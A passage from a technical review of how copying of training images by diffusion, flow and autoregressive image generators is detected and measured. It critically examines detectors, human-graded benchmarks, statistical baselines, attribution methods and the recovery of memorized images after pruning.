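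The copies had also become less exact. One prompt for a round beach towel no longer reproduced the original shop photograph in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but the pictures still showed a person in the same distinctive pose. Yarkoni and colleagues recognised the pose because they already knew the template from version 1.4. An auditor without that knowledge would probably have missed it, and a whole-image fingerprint might not have matched the pictures to the original.

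The only figure for a recent flow model comes from Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), whose paper *You Don't Need All That Attention* is about preventing copies during generation. They ran Stable Diffusion 3.0 on 500 prompts that Webster had identified as memorized by older models. Only 39 prompts gave an SSCD similarity above 0.3, and those 39 averaged 0.337, so few can have reached the threshold of 0.5 that Somepalli and colleagues used, let alone 0.75.

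That is good evidence that Stable Diffusion 3.0 rarely reproduces the images that version 1.4 had memorized, at least from the same captions, but poor evidence about copying in general. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the prompts were made for earlier models. A new model may have memorized other images, or the same images under other captions. The test also compared each picture only with the image paired with its prompt, so it could miss copies of other images. In Webster's results for Stable Diffusion 1, 37 of the 153 copies matched a different image.

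*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues, 2026) examines how memorization arises in diffusion and flow models. One of its diffusion models was trained on only 4,096 photographs of celebrities. Such experiments help explain the mechanism, but they can't replace an audit of a released text-to-image model because small training sets make copying much more likely.

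### Autoregressive models

Autoregressive image generators, like language models, predict each token or group of tokens from the earlier ones. Their tokens are codes that represent a picture. An auditor can therefore supply the beginning of a training image and check whether the model reproduces the rest.

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, searched for training images in the output of models trained on ImageNet. With only 5,000 generations, they extracted 698 training images from the largest version of VAR, which builds a picture from coarse to fine. They extracted 36 from the largest version of RAR, which predicts one token at a time, and 5 from the largest version of MAR, which uses a small diffusion model to choose its tokens. They attribute MAR's lower number to the diffusion model.

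Kowalczuk and colleagues contrast their 5,000 generations with the 175 million that Nasr and colleagues needed. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of model, because part of the original image is a far stronger hint than a caption. The autoregressive models in this test also take a category rather than a text prompt. The result shows that these models can store many training images in recoverable form, but it does not measure how often an ordinary text prompt would produce a copy.

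The counts also vary between studies. *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* (2025) reports a baseline of 672 extractable images in the same version of VAR and 75 in the same version of RAR, where Kowalczuk and colleagues found 36. Changing the parts of the networks most responsible for memorization reduced the counts to 110 for VAR and 26 for RAR.

### Continued reliance on the 2023 prompts

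Most research on preventing copies still uses Webster's prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 2.0, both from 2022. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested version 1.4 on all 500 prompts and version 2.0 on 219 that others had selected. *Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the memorization rate of version 1.4 to 0.0%.

This choice is practical because the training images are known, the prompts reliably produce copies, and new methods can be compared with old ones. But the prompts vary more than the label "memorized" suggests. Kim and colleagues, who studied how memorization arises during denoising, could obtain paired training images for only 446 of them. They counted a prompt as memorized if any of 20 generated pictures had an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the paired image.

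Zhao and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.524 over all 500 prompts on version 1.4 and 0.333 on version 2.0. They warn that including weakly memorized prompts makes a method for reducing copying look better than it is, so their main test used only prompts with a similarity above 0.7. On version 1.4, their method almost eliminated near-identical copies, reducing their average similarity from 0.875 to 0.079. It left much of the template copying, for which the average fell only from 0.776 to 0.517.

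Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, checked how many supposedly memorized images stand up to a statistical test. They used 61 images from MemBench, a benchmark of prompts that trigger copying in Stable Diffusion. For each image, they compared its score with those of *N* control images that the model had not memorized, each with pictures generated in the same way:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

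With the false discovery rate limited to 5%, 36 of the 61 images passed. Using each image's highest score, which also picks up occasional copying, raised the number to 46. The remaining images may still be memorized, since failing only means that the evidence was too weak.

The controls made a large difference. Majhi and Bagchi also tested whether the generated pictures resembled the target image more than random images. This simpler test wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 controls, about a quarter. A picture generated from a caption about a lighthouse will usually look more like the lighthouse photograph paired with that caption than like random photographs, even if the model has copied nothing.

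Better statistics cannot correct for the narrow choice of prompts. Webster started from whole images that occurred many times along with their captions. Yarkoni and colleagues note that this leaves out images that share only a region and part of their caption with others. A method that works on all 500 prompts may therefore fail on these partly repeated images. It may also not work on newer models. Zhao and colleagues had to leave one earlier method out of their test on Stable Diffusion 3.0 because it did not apply to that model's design.

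Measuring how much newer models copy would require a new search like those by Nasr and colleagues or Webster, starting from the repeated images in each model's training set. Outsiders can't do this for Midjourney because it doesn't disclose its data. They could do it for a model trained on an open collection such as MONET, where the remaining templates would be an obvious place to start.

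## Tests of the detectors against known or human-labelled copies

Audits of released models report how many outputs a detector flagged, but not how many copies it missed or how many of its matches were wrong. To measure these errors, researchers need a way to identify copies without relying on the detector. Some ask people to grade pairs of images. Others train a model themselves so that they can control which images are repeated in its training data. Still others add a mark to each training image that the model can reliably reproduce only by memorizing it.

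### Pairs graded by people

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models*, collected human grades for 40,000 pairs, each with one generated and one real image:

1. They compared 1.8 million prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion with the titles of 12 million images from LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of LAION's more attractive pictures.
2. They kept the 40,000 combinations in which prompt and title were most alike.
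3. They generated a picture from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and paired it with the real image that had the matching title.
4. Ten trained people graded the pairs from 0 (no replication) to 5 (total replication).

Each person received 4,000 pairs and set aside about 600 as uncertain, and the group then settled those by vote. The other 85% of the grades therefore each depend on one person's judgement, and the paper doesn't report how often two graders would have agreed.

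| Grade | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% |
| 2 | 18.1% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 0 | 15.9% |

Almost a quarter of the pairs received a 4 or 5, which is a lot for images matched only by their text. Nasr and colleagues found near-identical copies for only about 0.03% of the most duplicated captions, so the graders must have accepted much looser resemblances as replication.

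Wang and colleagues used 4,000 of the pairs to test existing detectors. They measured how well each detector's similarity scores correlated with the grades. They also multiplied each similarity by 5 to get a predicted grade *p*, and compared it with the human grade *l*:

$$\text{relative deviation}=\frac{|p-l|}{\max(5-l,\;l)}$$

The denominator is the largest possible error for that grade. Predicting 0 for a pair graded 3 gives a deviation of 100%, while predicting 2 for a pair graded 5 gives 60%.

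| Detector | Correlation with grades | Mean relative deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, a general model that reads images and text | 47.3% | 38.7% |
| DINOv2 | 39.0% | 32.9% |
| CLIP | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| SSCD | 29.1% | 62.3% |
| SimCLR | 7.2% | 49.4% |

The deviation counts unfairly against SSCD, because auditors don't read a similarity of 0.5 as a half-copied image. The correlation doesn't depend on the scale, but it increases when a detector separates grade 1 from grade 3, a distinction that auditors of copying don't need.

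In a further test, Wang and colleagues used only pairs that they had confirmed by hand as deserving the highest grade, 100 from each of seven generators. SSCD's average similarity was 0.12 for the pairs from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.30 for those from DeepFloyd IF, the highest of the seven. A threshold of 0.5 would probably miss most of these pairs. Among the individual pairs whose scores the paper prints, four graded 5 had SSCD similarities between 0.04 and 0.16, while one graded 0 had 0.23.

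The low scores probably reflect people giving top grades to pictures that share a subject and composition but few exact details. SSCD's designers would not count many of these as copies, so the test partly measures disagreement about what a copy is. The scores don't mean that SSCD misses near-identical copies. Zhao and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.875 among those they studied, although they had chosen prompts that scored above 0.7.

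The average score for clear cases can also make a poor detector look good, because a detector that gave every pair a similarity of 1 would have the highest average. SimCLR averaged 0.63 on the Stable Diffusion pairs, five times as much as SSCD, but its scores had almost no relation to the grades.

### A detector trained on the grades

Wang and colleagues used the remaining 36,000 pairs to train a detector of their own, PDF-Embedding. SSCD computes one descriptor per image, whereas this network computes six, *c*₀ to *c*₅, one for each grade. To compare a real image *r* with a generated image *g*, the software calculates six cosine similarities and chooses the grade *k* with the highest:

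$$\text{grade}(r,g)=\arg\max_{k}\;\cos\big(c_k(r),\,c_k(g)\big)$$

PDF stands for probability density function. Instead of a single correct grade, the network learns to match a set of weights that decrease with distance from the human grade *l*:

$$w_k\propto e^{-\lambda|k-l|}$$

If λ halves the weight with each step away from the human grade, a pair graded 3 has 38% of its weight on grade 3, 19% each on grades 2 and 4, 10% each on grades 1 and 5, and 5% on grade 0. Predicting a 4 is therefore a smaller error than predicting a 0. Spreading the weight across grades raised the correlation with human grades to 56.3%, from 37.6% when the same network learned a single correct grade per pair. A correlation of 56.3% still accounts for only about a third of the variation in the grades.

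### Why the estimate is 10 to 20% instead of 1.88%

Wang and colleagues then applied PDF-Embedding to pictures from six generators, using the 12 million LAION-Aesthetics images as the gallery. They counted a picture as a replica if the detector graded it 4 or 5 against any gallery image. The replication rate was lowest for SDXL, at 10.9%, and highest for Midjourney, at 20.2%. New Bing, DALL·E 2, DeepFloyd IF and GLIDE had rates between 16% and 19%.

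The audit that produced the 1.88% figure for Stable Diffusion 1.4 also searched 12 million images, so the size of the gallery doesn't explain the gap. The prompts don't explain it either, since that audit used training captions, which should cause more copying than ordinary users' prompts.

*Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) allows a closer comparison. They generated a picture with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from each of 100,000 user prompts, taken from the same collection that Wang and colleagues used, and searched about 400 million training images. Only 1.2% of the pictures had an SSCD similarity above 0.5. PDF-Embedding flagged 10.9% of SDXL's pictures and 17.5% of DeepFloyd IF's, using prompts from that collection and a gallery about one thirty-third the size. The models differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the detector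 and its broader definition of a replica. For example, one match that Wang and colleagues present as a success pairs a generated picture of the film character Groot's whole body with a gallery image of only his face.

False matches may account for much of the rest. Wang and colleagues describe false matches between pictures that share a common element, such as grass, helmets or buildings, and between pictures that share only a theme or style, but they did not measure how often either kind occurs. The software compares each picture with 12 million others, so it would flag about 11% of original pictures if it made one false match per 100 million unrelated pairs, and about 21% if it made one per 50 million. False matches alone could produce the whole range from 10 to 20%, and a test on 4,000 pairs is too small to detect errors this rare. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that a tenth or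 more of these models' pictures copy anything. It also doesn't show copying from training data in every case, because outsiders don't know which of the gallery images some models, such as Midjourney, were trained on.

### Expert labels for medical scans

Human labels give a clearer result when duplicates are narrowly defined. In *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*, Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues (2025) trained a text-to-image model on 2,195 brain scans. They repeated each scan up to 15 times and put its identification number in the prompt, which encouraged memorization. Three experts then labelled 13,170 pairs of real and generated scans as different, similar or duplicate. Duplicates could differ in features such as noise, brightness or position, but not in anatomy.

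The table shows how well four methods identified the duplicates. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of corresponding areas in two images. DeepSSIM is a network that Scardace and colleagues trained to predict the SSIM of two scans even when the scans aren't aligned.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Recall after random flips, rotations and contrast changes |
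|---|---|---|---|
| A measure based on SSCD | 29.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
| A descriptor trained on the scans themselves | 82.9% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| SSIM | 100% | 99.97% | 1.5% |
| DeepSSIM | 88.7% | 91.8% | 91.2% |

SSCD found every duplicate but also flagged most of the other pairs. The published rates imply that a little under a quarter of the pairs were duplicates, so labelling every pair a duplicate would have given almost the same precision. On chest X-rays, SSCD's precision was 11.4%. SSCD was trained on ordinary photographs, which vary much more than brain scans do, so the similarity threshold used for web images is far too low for scans.

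Scardace and colleagues attribute SSIM's near-perfect result to the exact alignment of the pairs. But a formula rarely matches human labels on almost all of 13,170 pairs, so the labels may not be fully independent of SSIM. That would also inflate DeepSSIM's result. The sharp drop in SSIM's performance after flips and rotations is easier to trust, because it follows from how SSIM works, and pixel distance has the same weakness.

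### Models trained on repeated images

Somepalli and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small sets of images with controlled repetition. One set had 10,000 random images from LAION. In some versions, training used certain images five times as often as the others. Each fine-tuned model generated 4,000 pictures, and the researchers measured the SSCD similarity between each picture and its nearest training image. They summarised these scores by the 95th percentile, which only the top 200 pictures exceed.

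| Training data | 95th percentile of SSCD similarity |
|---|---|
| No extra repetition | 0.638 |
| Images repeated with varied captions | 0.576 |
| Images and captions repeated together | 0.663 |

The score was highest when images and captions repeated together, which fits the idea that a caption acts as a key for retrieving a stored image. But as the researchers increased the repetition in this set, the score peaked at a factor of 10 and then fell.

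Nobody labelled the 4,000 pictures, so the experiment can't measure SSCD's precision or recall. It shows only whether the score responds to a likely cause of copying. The summary score, the 95th percentile of similarity, can also miss changes among the closest copies. If a method for preventing copying reduced the 100 highest similarities from 0.9 to 0.7, a 95th percentile of 0.638 would not change. *SolidMark* illustrates this problem and recommends counting the pictures above several thresholds instead.

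As a control, Somepalli and colleagues compared the training images with each other to get a baseline similarity score. On a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, images from the model trained without extra repetition resembled the training photographs less than those photographs resembled one another, so their similarity scores did not indicate copying. On the LAION set, even the model trained without extra repetition scored above the baseline.

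The clearest errors came from the search with user prompts, where Somepalli and colleagues found that simple textures, similar styles and cartoon-like drawings caused some false matches above 0.5. They suggest that SSCD has trouble with drawings because it was trained mostly on photographs. They say the 1.2% rate is probably an underestimate because the search must have missed some copies, but they did not count the false matches, which raise the rate.

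These errors also affect a finding about which images models memorize. In the LAION set, pictures with high SSCD similarity tended to match simpler training images, with correlations of −0.32 and −0.29 for two measures of complexity. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that models memorize simple images more readily. That may be true, but SSCD would produce the same pattern if it gave high scores to simple images that the model had not copied. Testing this explanation requires a measure of memorization that doesn't rely on resemblance.

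### Testing memory with a random border

*SolidMark* describes such a measure. Before training, the software adds a grey border to every training image and picks its brightness *k* at random between 0 (black) and 1 (white). After training, the tester gives the model one of these images and its caption, but without the border, and asks the model to fill the border in. The average brightness of the new border is the model's answer *k̂*, and the image counts as memorized if

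$$|\hat{k}-k|\le\delta$$

where δ is the allowed error. The picture contains no information about the brightness of its border. A model that has learned only what such pictures generally look like can do no better than guess. The tester can check any chosen training image directly, without waiting for the model to produce it and without deciding how much resemblance makes a copy.

A guess can still succeed, with a probability of up to 2δ, because an answer counts if it is within δ of the true value. The table shows the number of hits reported for three training sets, with the most expected by chance in brackets. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, STL-10 of photographs of ten kinds of object, and LAION-5K of 5,000 random LAION images. The figures for LAION-5K assume one test per image.

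| Training set | Images tested | Hits within 0.1 | Hits within 0.05 | Hits within 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5,000 | 924 (1,000) | 466 (500) | 37 (50) |
| STL-10 | 10,000 | 1,879 (2,000) | 977 (1,000) | 81 (100) |
| LAION-5K | 5,000 | 1,085 (1,000) | 557 (500) | 68 (50) |

The paper presents the CelebA result as proof that the method can measure memorization in models without text prompts, but guessing would have produced about as many hits. Only the LAION-5K model did better than luck. If the model always recalls the borders of memorized images and guesses the rest, the memorized share *m* follows from the share of hits *h*:

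$$m=\frac{h-2\delta}{1-2\delta}$$

For LAION-5K, *h* is 0.217 at an allowed error of 0.1, which gives a memorized share of about 2%. When the researchers rotated these images by one degree before the test, the hits fell to 1,008, 502 and 51, almost exactly the numbers expected by chance. This supports the paper's claim that the model's memory of the borders depends on exact pixels, although one of the blurred versions still produced 1,089 hits at the widest allowed error.

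Chance also complicates the paper's test of repeated images. The researchers gave each copy of an image its own border, tried each image ten times, and accepted an answer that matched any of the borders. The share of images with a hit within 0.005 rose from 10% for those with two copies to 36% for those with five. But each extra copy adds another correct answer, and with five borders and ten attempts, guessing could succeed for about 40% of images.

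The random border is therefore a sound idea, but most of its published results need correcting for chance. It works only for models trained on bordered images, so it can't be used to audit a model that is already public. It may be most useful for comparing training methods.

*SolidMark* also tested pixel distance on a model trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The researchers used the correction that Nasr and colleagues had introduced for images with many close neighbours, and compared the pictures tile by tile. Even so, the ten closest matches among 5,000 generated pictures were mostly blurry and nearly a single colour, and the researchers judged none to be a copy.

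### A pixel rule and SSCD on the same models

If two detectors that work in different ways find similar rates of copying, the result is less likely to be an error of either one. An October 2026 study made this comparison on CIFAR-10. Wang, Wang and Cai (2026), in *Controlling Polar Exposure to Delay Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained small diffusion models on 2,000 photographs with different optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network during training. Both detectors flagged a generated picture if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest:

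$$d_1<\tfrac{1}{3}d_2$$

One detector compared pictures by pixel distance and the other by the distance between their SSCD descriptors. Each checked 10,000 pictures from every model. The rates are averages over five training runs.

| Optimizer | Flagged by the pixel rule | Flagged by the SSCD rule |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1.30% | 1.18% |
| AdamW | 2.44% | 2.26% |
| QGD, the study's own method | 3.96% | 3.55% |
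| Muon | 16.02% | 13.52% |

The SSCD rule flagged 7 to 16% fewer pictures than the pixel rule, but both ranked these four optimizers the same way. The agreement on QGD is especially useful because QGD changes the training when the pixel rule detects too much copying, which could have produced a model whose copies the pixel rule misses. The SSCD rule did not influence the training, and it still flagged a similar share of QGD's pictures.

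Similar rates don't prove that the detectors flag the same pictures, and the study can't measure the overlap because each detector examined a separate sample. For Muon, the overlap could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 13.52% of the pictures.

The two detectors were also likely to agree because the training used no crops or mirrored versions, so a copied photograph lines up with the original and pixel distance works well. The rule is strict as well. If the second-nearest training image has an SSCD similarity of 0.2, the nearest must be above 0.91 to count, whereas other audits use thresholds of 0.5 or 0.75. The study is good evidence that the two detectors agree about near-identical copies of small, aligned photographs, but it provides little evidence about templates, partial copies or larger images.

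### A detector that combines three kinds of feature

Another way to use different kinds of evidence is to combine them in a single score. Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*, describe a detector called ADMCD that computes three descriptors for each image. One represents small patches, one comes from CLIP and represents the subject, and one represents texture. A small network merges them into one descriptor, and a cosine similarity above 0.938 counts as a copy. For each copy, the software then calculates a weighted average of the three separate similarities:

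$$\bar S=0.24\,S_{\text{patch}}+0.38\,S_{\text{CLIP}}+0.38\,S_{\text{texture}}$$

An average above 0.970 means a close copy, and a lower one means a copy of style.

Chen and colleagues evaluated the detector on about 1,200 pairs, of which about 25 were close copies, about 200 were copies of style, and about 1,000 were not copies. They chose the threshold and weights that gave the highest accuracy, but the close copies had little effect on accuracy because there were so few of them. A detector that missed all 25 and got everything else right would be 98% accurate. They also describe choosing the threshold on the same pairs they used for the evaluation, which makes any result on those pairs look better than it would be on new ones.

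The pairs without copying were also easy to classify, because the researchers paired each generated picture with a random training image of the same class. An audit compares each output with the most similar image in a large gallery, which is much harder to tell from a copy. The test therefore gives no useful estimate of how often ADMCD would report false matches in an audit.

Chen and colleagues also took one generated picture that matched a training image and edited it in ten ways. The table shows six of the edits.

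| Edit | ADMCD similarity | SSCD similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.974 | 0.680 |
| 20% cropped | 0.970 | 0.577 |
| Blurred | 0.940 | 0.443 |
| Rotated by 30° | 0.939 | 0.489 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise added | 0.923 | 0.594 |
| Mirrored | 0.886 | 0.404 |
| 10% covered | 0.748 | 0.391 |

The paper describes ADMCD's scores as high and stable, but seven of the ten edited pictures scored below the detector's own threshold of 0.938. At a threshold of 0.5, SSCD would have missed eight. On a second pair, three of ten edits scored below 0.938 with ADMCD, although the paper treats all ten as successful because they stayed above 0.85. Two pairs are too few to compare the detectors, but they show that a score that looks stable can still fall below the match threshold.

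Covering a tenth of the first picture lowered both scores more than any other edit did. A model that reproduces a photograph but replaces one object makes a similar change, so the detectors may miss such partial copies. Comparing regions separately, as the 2022 audit by Somepalli and colleagues did, reduces this problem but makes chance matches more likely.

ADMCD measured a copying rate of 7.4% for the base version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, about six times the 1.2% that SSCD measured for Stable Diffusion 2.1 with user prompts. The two tests used different prompts and galleries, and ADMCD's rate includes copies of style, which most audits exclude.

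### The errors of each detector

The tests point to different weaknesses, some of which follow from how the detector works:

| Detector | Copies it tends to miss | What it tends to over-report |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | Cropped, shifted or mirrored copies, and templates with a new design | Blurry or nearly single-coloured pictures |
| SSCD | Loose copies with a new pose or layout, and partial copies | Simple textures, shared styles, drawings, and medical scans |
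| PDF-Embedding | Not measured separately | Common objects and shared themes |
| ADMCD | Mirrored, noisy or partly covered copies | Not measured on close look-alikes |
| Random border | Weakly memorized images | Lucky guesses |

An audit for near-identical copies can sensibly use both SSCD and pixel distance, because SSCD often gives a high score to cropped copies that pixel distance misses. The auditor can then inspect the images that only one of them flags. For looser copies, PDF-Embedding agrees with human judgement better than SSCD does, but an auditor would need to measure its false matches against a gallery of millions of images before relying on it.

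## What a match, or the absence of one, shows about a model

Even an error-free detector only compares pictures. Before drawing a conclusion about the model, an auditor has to rule out other reasons why a generated picture might resemble a training image. If an audit finds no matches, the model may still replicate training images, because auditors can only test a limited set of prompts and compare the outputs with a limited gallery.

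### Resemblance and dependence

A generated picture resembles a training image if their fingerprints are close. It depends on the image if the model would have produced something different without it. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, distinguish the two, and they can be written as different quantities. Let *G*ₛ(*c*, *z*) be the picture that a model trained on the set *S* generates from the prompt *c* and the random noise *z*. Its dependence on the training image *i* is

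$$D_i=d\big(G_S(c,z),\;G_{S\setminus\{i\}}(c,z)\big)$$

where *d* is a distance between pictures and *S* \ {*i*} is the training set without that image. A fingerprint audit measures the distance between *G*ₛ(*c*, *z*) and *i* itself, which can be small for several reasons:

| Reason for the match | Effect of leaving the matched image out of training | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorized an image that occurs once | The match disappears | Retrain without the image |
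| The model memorized a picture that occurs hundreds of times | Almost none, because the other copies remain | Search the training set for near-duplicates |
| Many photographs share the composition | Almost none | Compare with images the model never saw |
| The detector made a mistake | None | Look at both pictures |

The amount of detail two pictures share helps to distinguish copying from coincidence. Two photographers could take similar pictures of the Eiffel Tower, but they would not capture the same pedestrians in the same positions. A generated picture that reproduces such accidental details is strong evidence that the model learned from some copy of the photograph, although it doesn't identify which file. An SSCD similarity just above 0.5 is much weaker evidence, because a shared composition may be enough to produce it.

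A diffusion model's output can depend very little on particular training images. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, then trained another from scratch without a random 40% of the data. Given the same random noise, the two models produced very similar pictures. The published examples are at most 64 by 64 pixels, and the experiment compares the two models' outputs with each other, so it doesn't show that a model could reproduce a specific photograph without having seen a copy of it.

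### A baseline from held-out images

An auditor can estimate how many matches ordinary resemblance would produce by searching the same gallery for matches to real photographs that were not used in training. Suppose 190 of 10,000 generated pictures and 60 of 10,000 held-out photographs pass the threshold. The excess is 130 pictures, or 1.3%, with a range of about 1.0 to 1.6% from sampling error. Someone still has to look at the 190 matches to find out which are coincidences.

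Duplicates make this baseline hard to build. In a crawl like LAION-2B, where almost a third of the images are near-duplicates, many held-out photographs would have a copy in the training set and match because of it. If the auditor removed those photographs with the same detector and threshold, none of the rest could match, so the baseline would always be zero. The auditor would have to judge the matching photographs by eye, or use photographs taken after the developer collected the training data. But newer photographs may show different subjects, which would change how often they resemble older ones.

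Generated pictures may also match more often by chance because they are more conventional than photographs, with centred subjects and familiar viewpoints. To account for this, the auditor uses a second baseline, prompting the model with the captions of held-out photographs and comparing each output with the photograph its caption describes. Any resemblance must then come from the caption, the model's general knowledge or another copy of the photograph in the training data.

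*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Stable Diffusion 1.4 was prompted with captions of training images, the average SSCD similarity between the output and the paired image was 0.90 for memorized images and 0.17 for non-memorized ones. The non-memorized images scored this low even though they were also in the training data. Comparing each output with only its paired image gives lower scores than searching a gallery of millions for the nearest one.

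### Attribution decay

Measuring how much a generated picture depends on a training image directly means retraining the model without that image and generating the picture again, which is impractical to do for every training image. In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT published a method in *Nature Communications* that avoids this retraining. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes their design, an ensemble of many smaller diffusion models that are each trained on a different part of the data. To find out what the ensemble would have generated without a certain image, the researchers switch off every model trained on it. In an ensemble of ten, for example, each image might be used to train five models, leaving five that were not trained on it.

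For each generated picture, they looked for the single removal that changed it most. They call the size of that change the counterfactual radius:

$$R=\max_i D_i$$

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections, including CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law:

$$R\propto n^{-\alpha}$$

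Here *n* is the number of training images and α is a positive constant. If α were 0.5, going from 256 images to 160,000 would make the radius 25 times smaller. Dai and Gifford call this trend attribution decay. They found it both when comparing images by pixels and when comparing them by meaning, and also in models with text prompts.

Murata and colleagues note that switching off members leaves a smaller ensemble than retraining without the image would. The smaller ensemble could itself change the generated picture, which would tend to exaggerate the image's influence. Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 separate models at small scale, without the switching method, and found the same decay, so the trend is well supported for collections of this size.

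The ensemble study is much less informative about near-replicas. MIT's account describes generated pictures in general and gives no separate result for copies of training images. Near-replicas are rare in audits of released models, so a few of them could depend heavily on one training image without noticeably changing the overall trend. The ensemble may also memorize less than a single model would, because some of its members never see a given image. Its largest training set had a little over 160,000 images, compared with about two billion in LAION-2B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion.

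Testing images one at a time understates how much a model's output depends on repeated images, which are the ones models are most likely to memorize. Suppose a training set contains 100 copies of one photograph and the model reproduces it. Removing any one copy leaves 99, so the output barely changes and the radius is close to zero, but removing all 100 would make the reproduction disappear. This is a problem for Dai's argument that an output can't be attributed to a piece of data if removing that piece leaves the output unchanged. Dai argues that if this holds for every piece in turn, the output can't be attributed to any of them.

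The remedy is to remove the whole group of near-duplicates at once, which requires a fingerprint search to find them. Removing everything by one artist only partly achieves this. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, shows an example from a model trained on works by 744 artists, alongside the versions it would have produced without each artist. When Yavuz asked about David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*, Dai called such cases speculative, but said that a model could still generate something similar if the data contained traces of the painting, such as parodies or photographs in which it is partly visible. Even an exact removal method therefore leaves in any copies that the search misses.

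Murata and colleagues build models from which a source's data can be removed exactly. They add to a shared base model a separate add-on for each source, such as an artist's portfolio, trained only on that source's data. Leaving out an add-on gives the same model as never having trained it. This works only for models built this way from the start, and it can't remove anything the base model learned. An auditor therefore can't use it to find which images a released model such as Stable Diffusion depends on.

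### What no matches in 10,000 images rules out

Suppose an audit of 10,000 generated images finds no near-replicas. If the true copying rate is *p* and the detector never misses a copy, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{10{,}000}=0.03\%$$

A higher rate would have produced at least one match more than 95% of the time. If the detector finds only a share *r* of the copies, and the gallery contains the source of only a share *g* of them, the bound for *n* images becomes

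$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n\,r\,g}$$

| Images generated | Copies the detector finds | Copies whose source is in the gallery | Upper bound on the copying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 100% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 100% | 0.0005% |

The audit is consistent with a near-replica rate of up to 0.05%, so a service that generated 10 million pictures a day could produce as many as 5,000 near-replicas a day.

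Testing more images reduces the sampling error but not the uncertainty about *g*, the detector's recall on generated copies. If *g* were 20% instead of 60%, the bound for 10,000 images would be 0.15%. An auditor can rarely measure *g* when the developer keeps the training set secret.

The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts that the auditor sampled. A clean result for random captions is weak evidence about product phrases like "blue Unisex T-Shirt", which Yarkoni and colleagues used to find templates. The number of prompts matters as well as the number of images. If about 3% of prompts of the sampled kind reliably produced a copy, an auditor who generated 100 images from each of 100 prompts would still have a 5% chance of choosing none of them.

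### Images that remain stored

A model can also contain an image that its original caption no longer produces. Kowalczuk and colleagues showed this with NeMo and Wanda, two methods that suppress memorized images by pruning, or switching off, the parts of the network that seem responsible for the copying. Copying largely stopped when the original captions were used as prompts.

The researchers then looked for other inputs that would bring the images back. Stable Diffusion converts a prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that guides the denoising. Instead of trying new words, they adjusted the embedding *y* directly, so that the pruned network would predict the noise in the target image *x* more accurately:

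$$y_{k+1}=y_k-\eta\,\nabla_y\,\mathcal L(x,\epsilon,y_k,t)$$

Here 𝓛 is the usual training loss, ε is fresh random noise, *t* is the noise level and η is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed. After 50 steps, the researchers generated ten pictures from the new embedding and counted the image as reproduced if at least one picture had an SSCD similarity to it above 0.7.

| Model and images | Reproduced from the original caption | Reproduced after the search |
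|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, pruned with NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, pruned with Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, pruned with NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, pruned with Wanda | 0% | 53% |
| Control: images that version 1.4 had not memorized | 0% | 0–2% |

An audit of the Wanda models with the original captions would have found no copies, even though more than half of the images were still recoverable.

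The control is the best evidence that the picture came from the model rather than from the search. The same 50 steps almost never reproduced an image that the model had not memorized, and forcing out such an image reliably took more than 500 steps. The control is needed because the search uses the target image at every step, and Stable Diffusion 1.4's embedding has 59,136 numbers, more than the 16,384 in the compressed image, so the embedding could in principle carry the whole picture.

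The result also depends on the threshold. The search raised the control images' average similarity from 0.17 to 0.48, so many of them would have counted as copies at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.7, the difference between stored and unstored images is clear.

The researchers also searched from 100 random starting embeddings for one memorized image, and every search succeeded. Blocking inputs close to the original caption would therefore not have been enough. Retraining the whole network on many such embeddings worked much better, cutting the share of recoverable images to 2% in version 1.4 and 6% in version 2.0.

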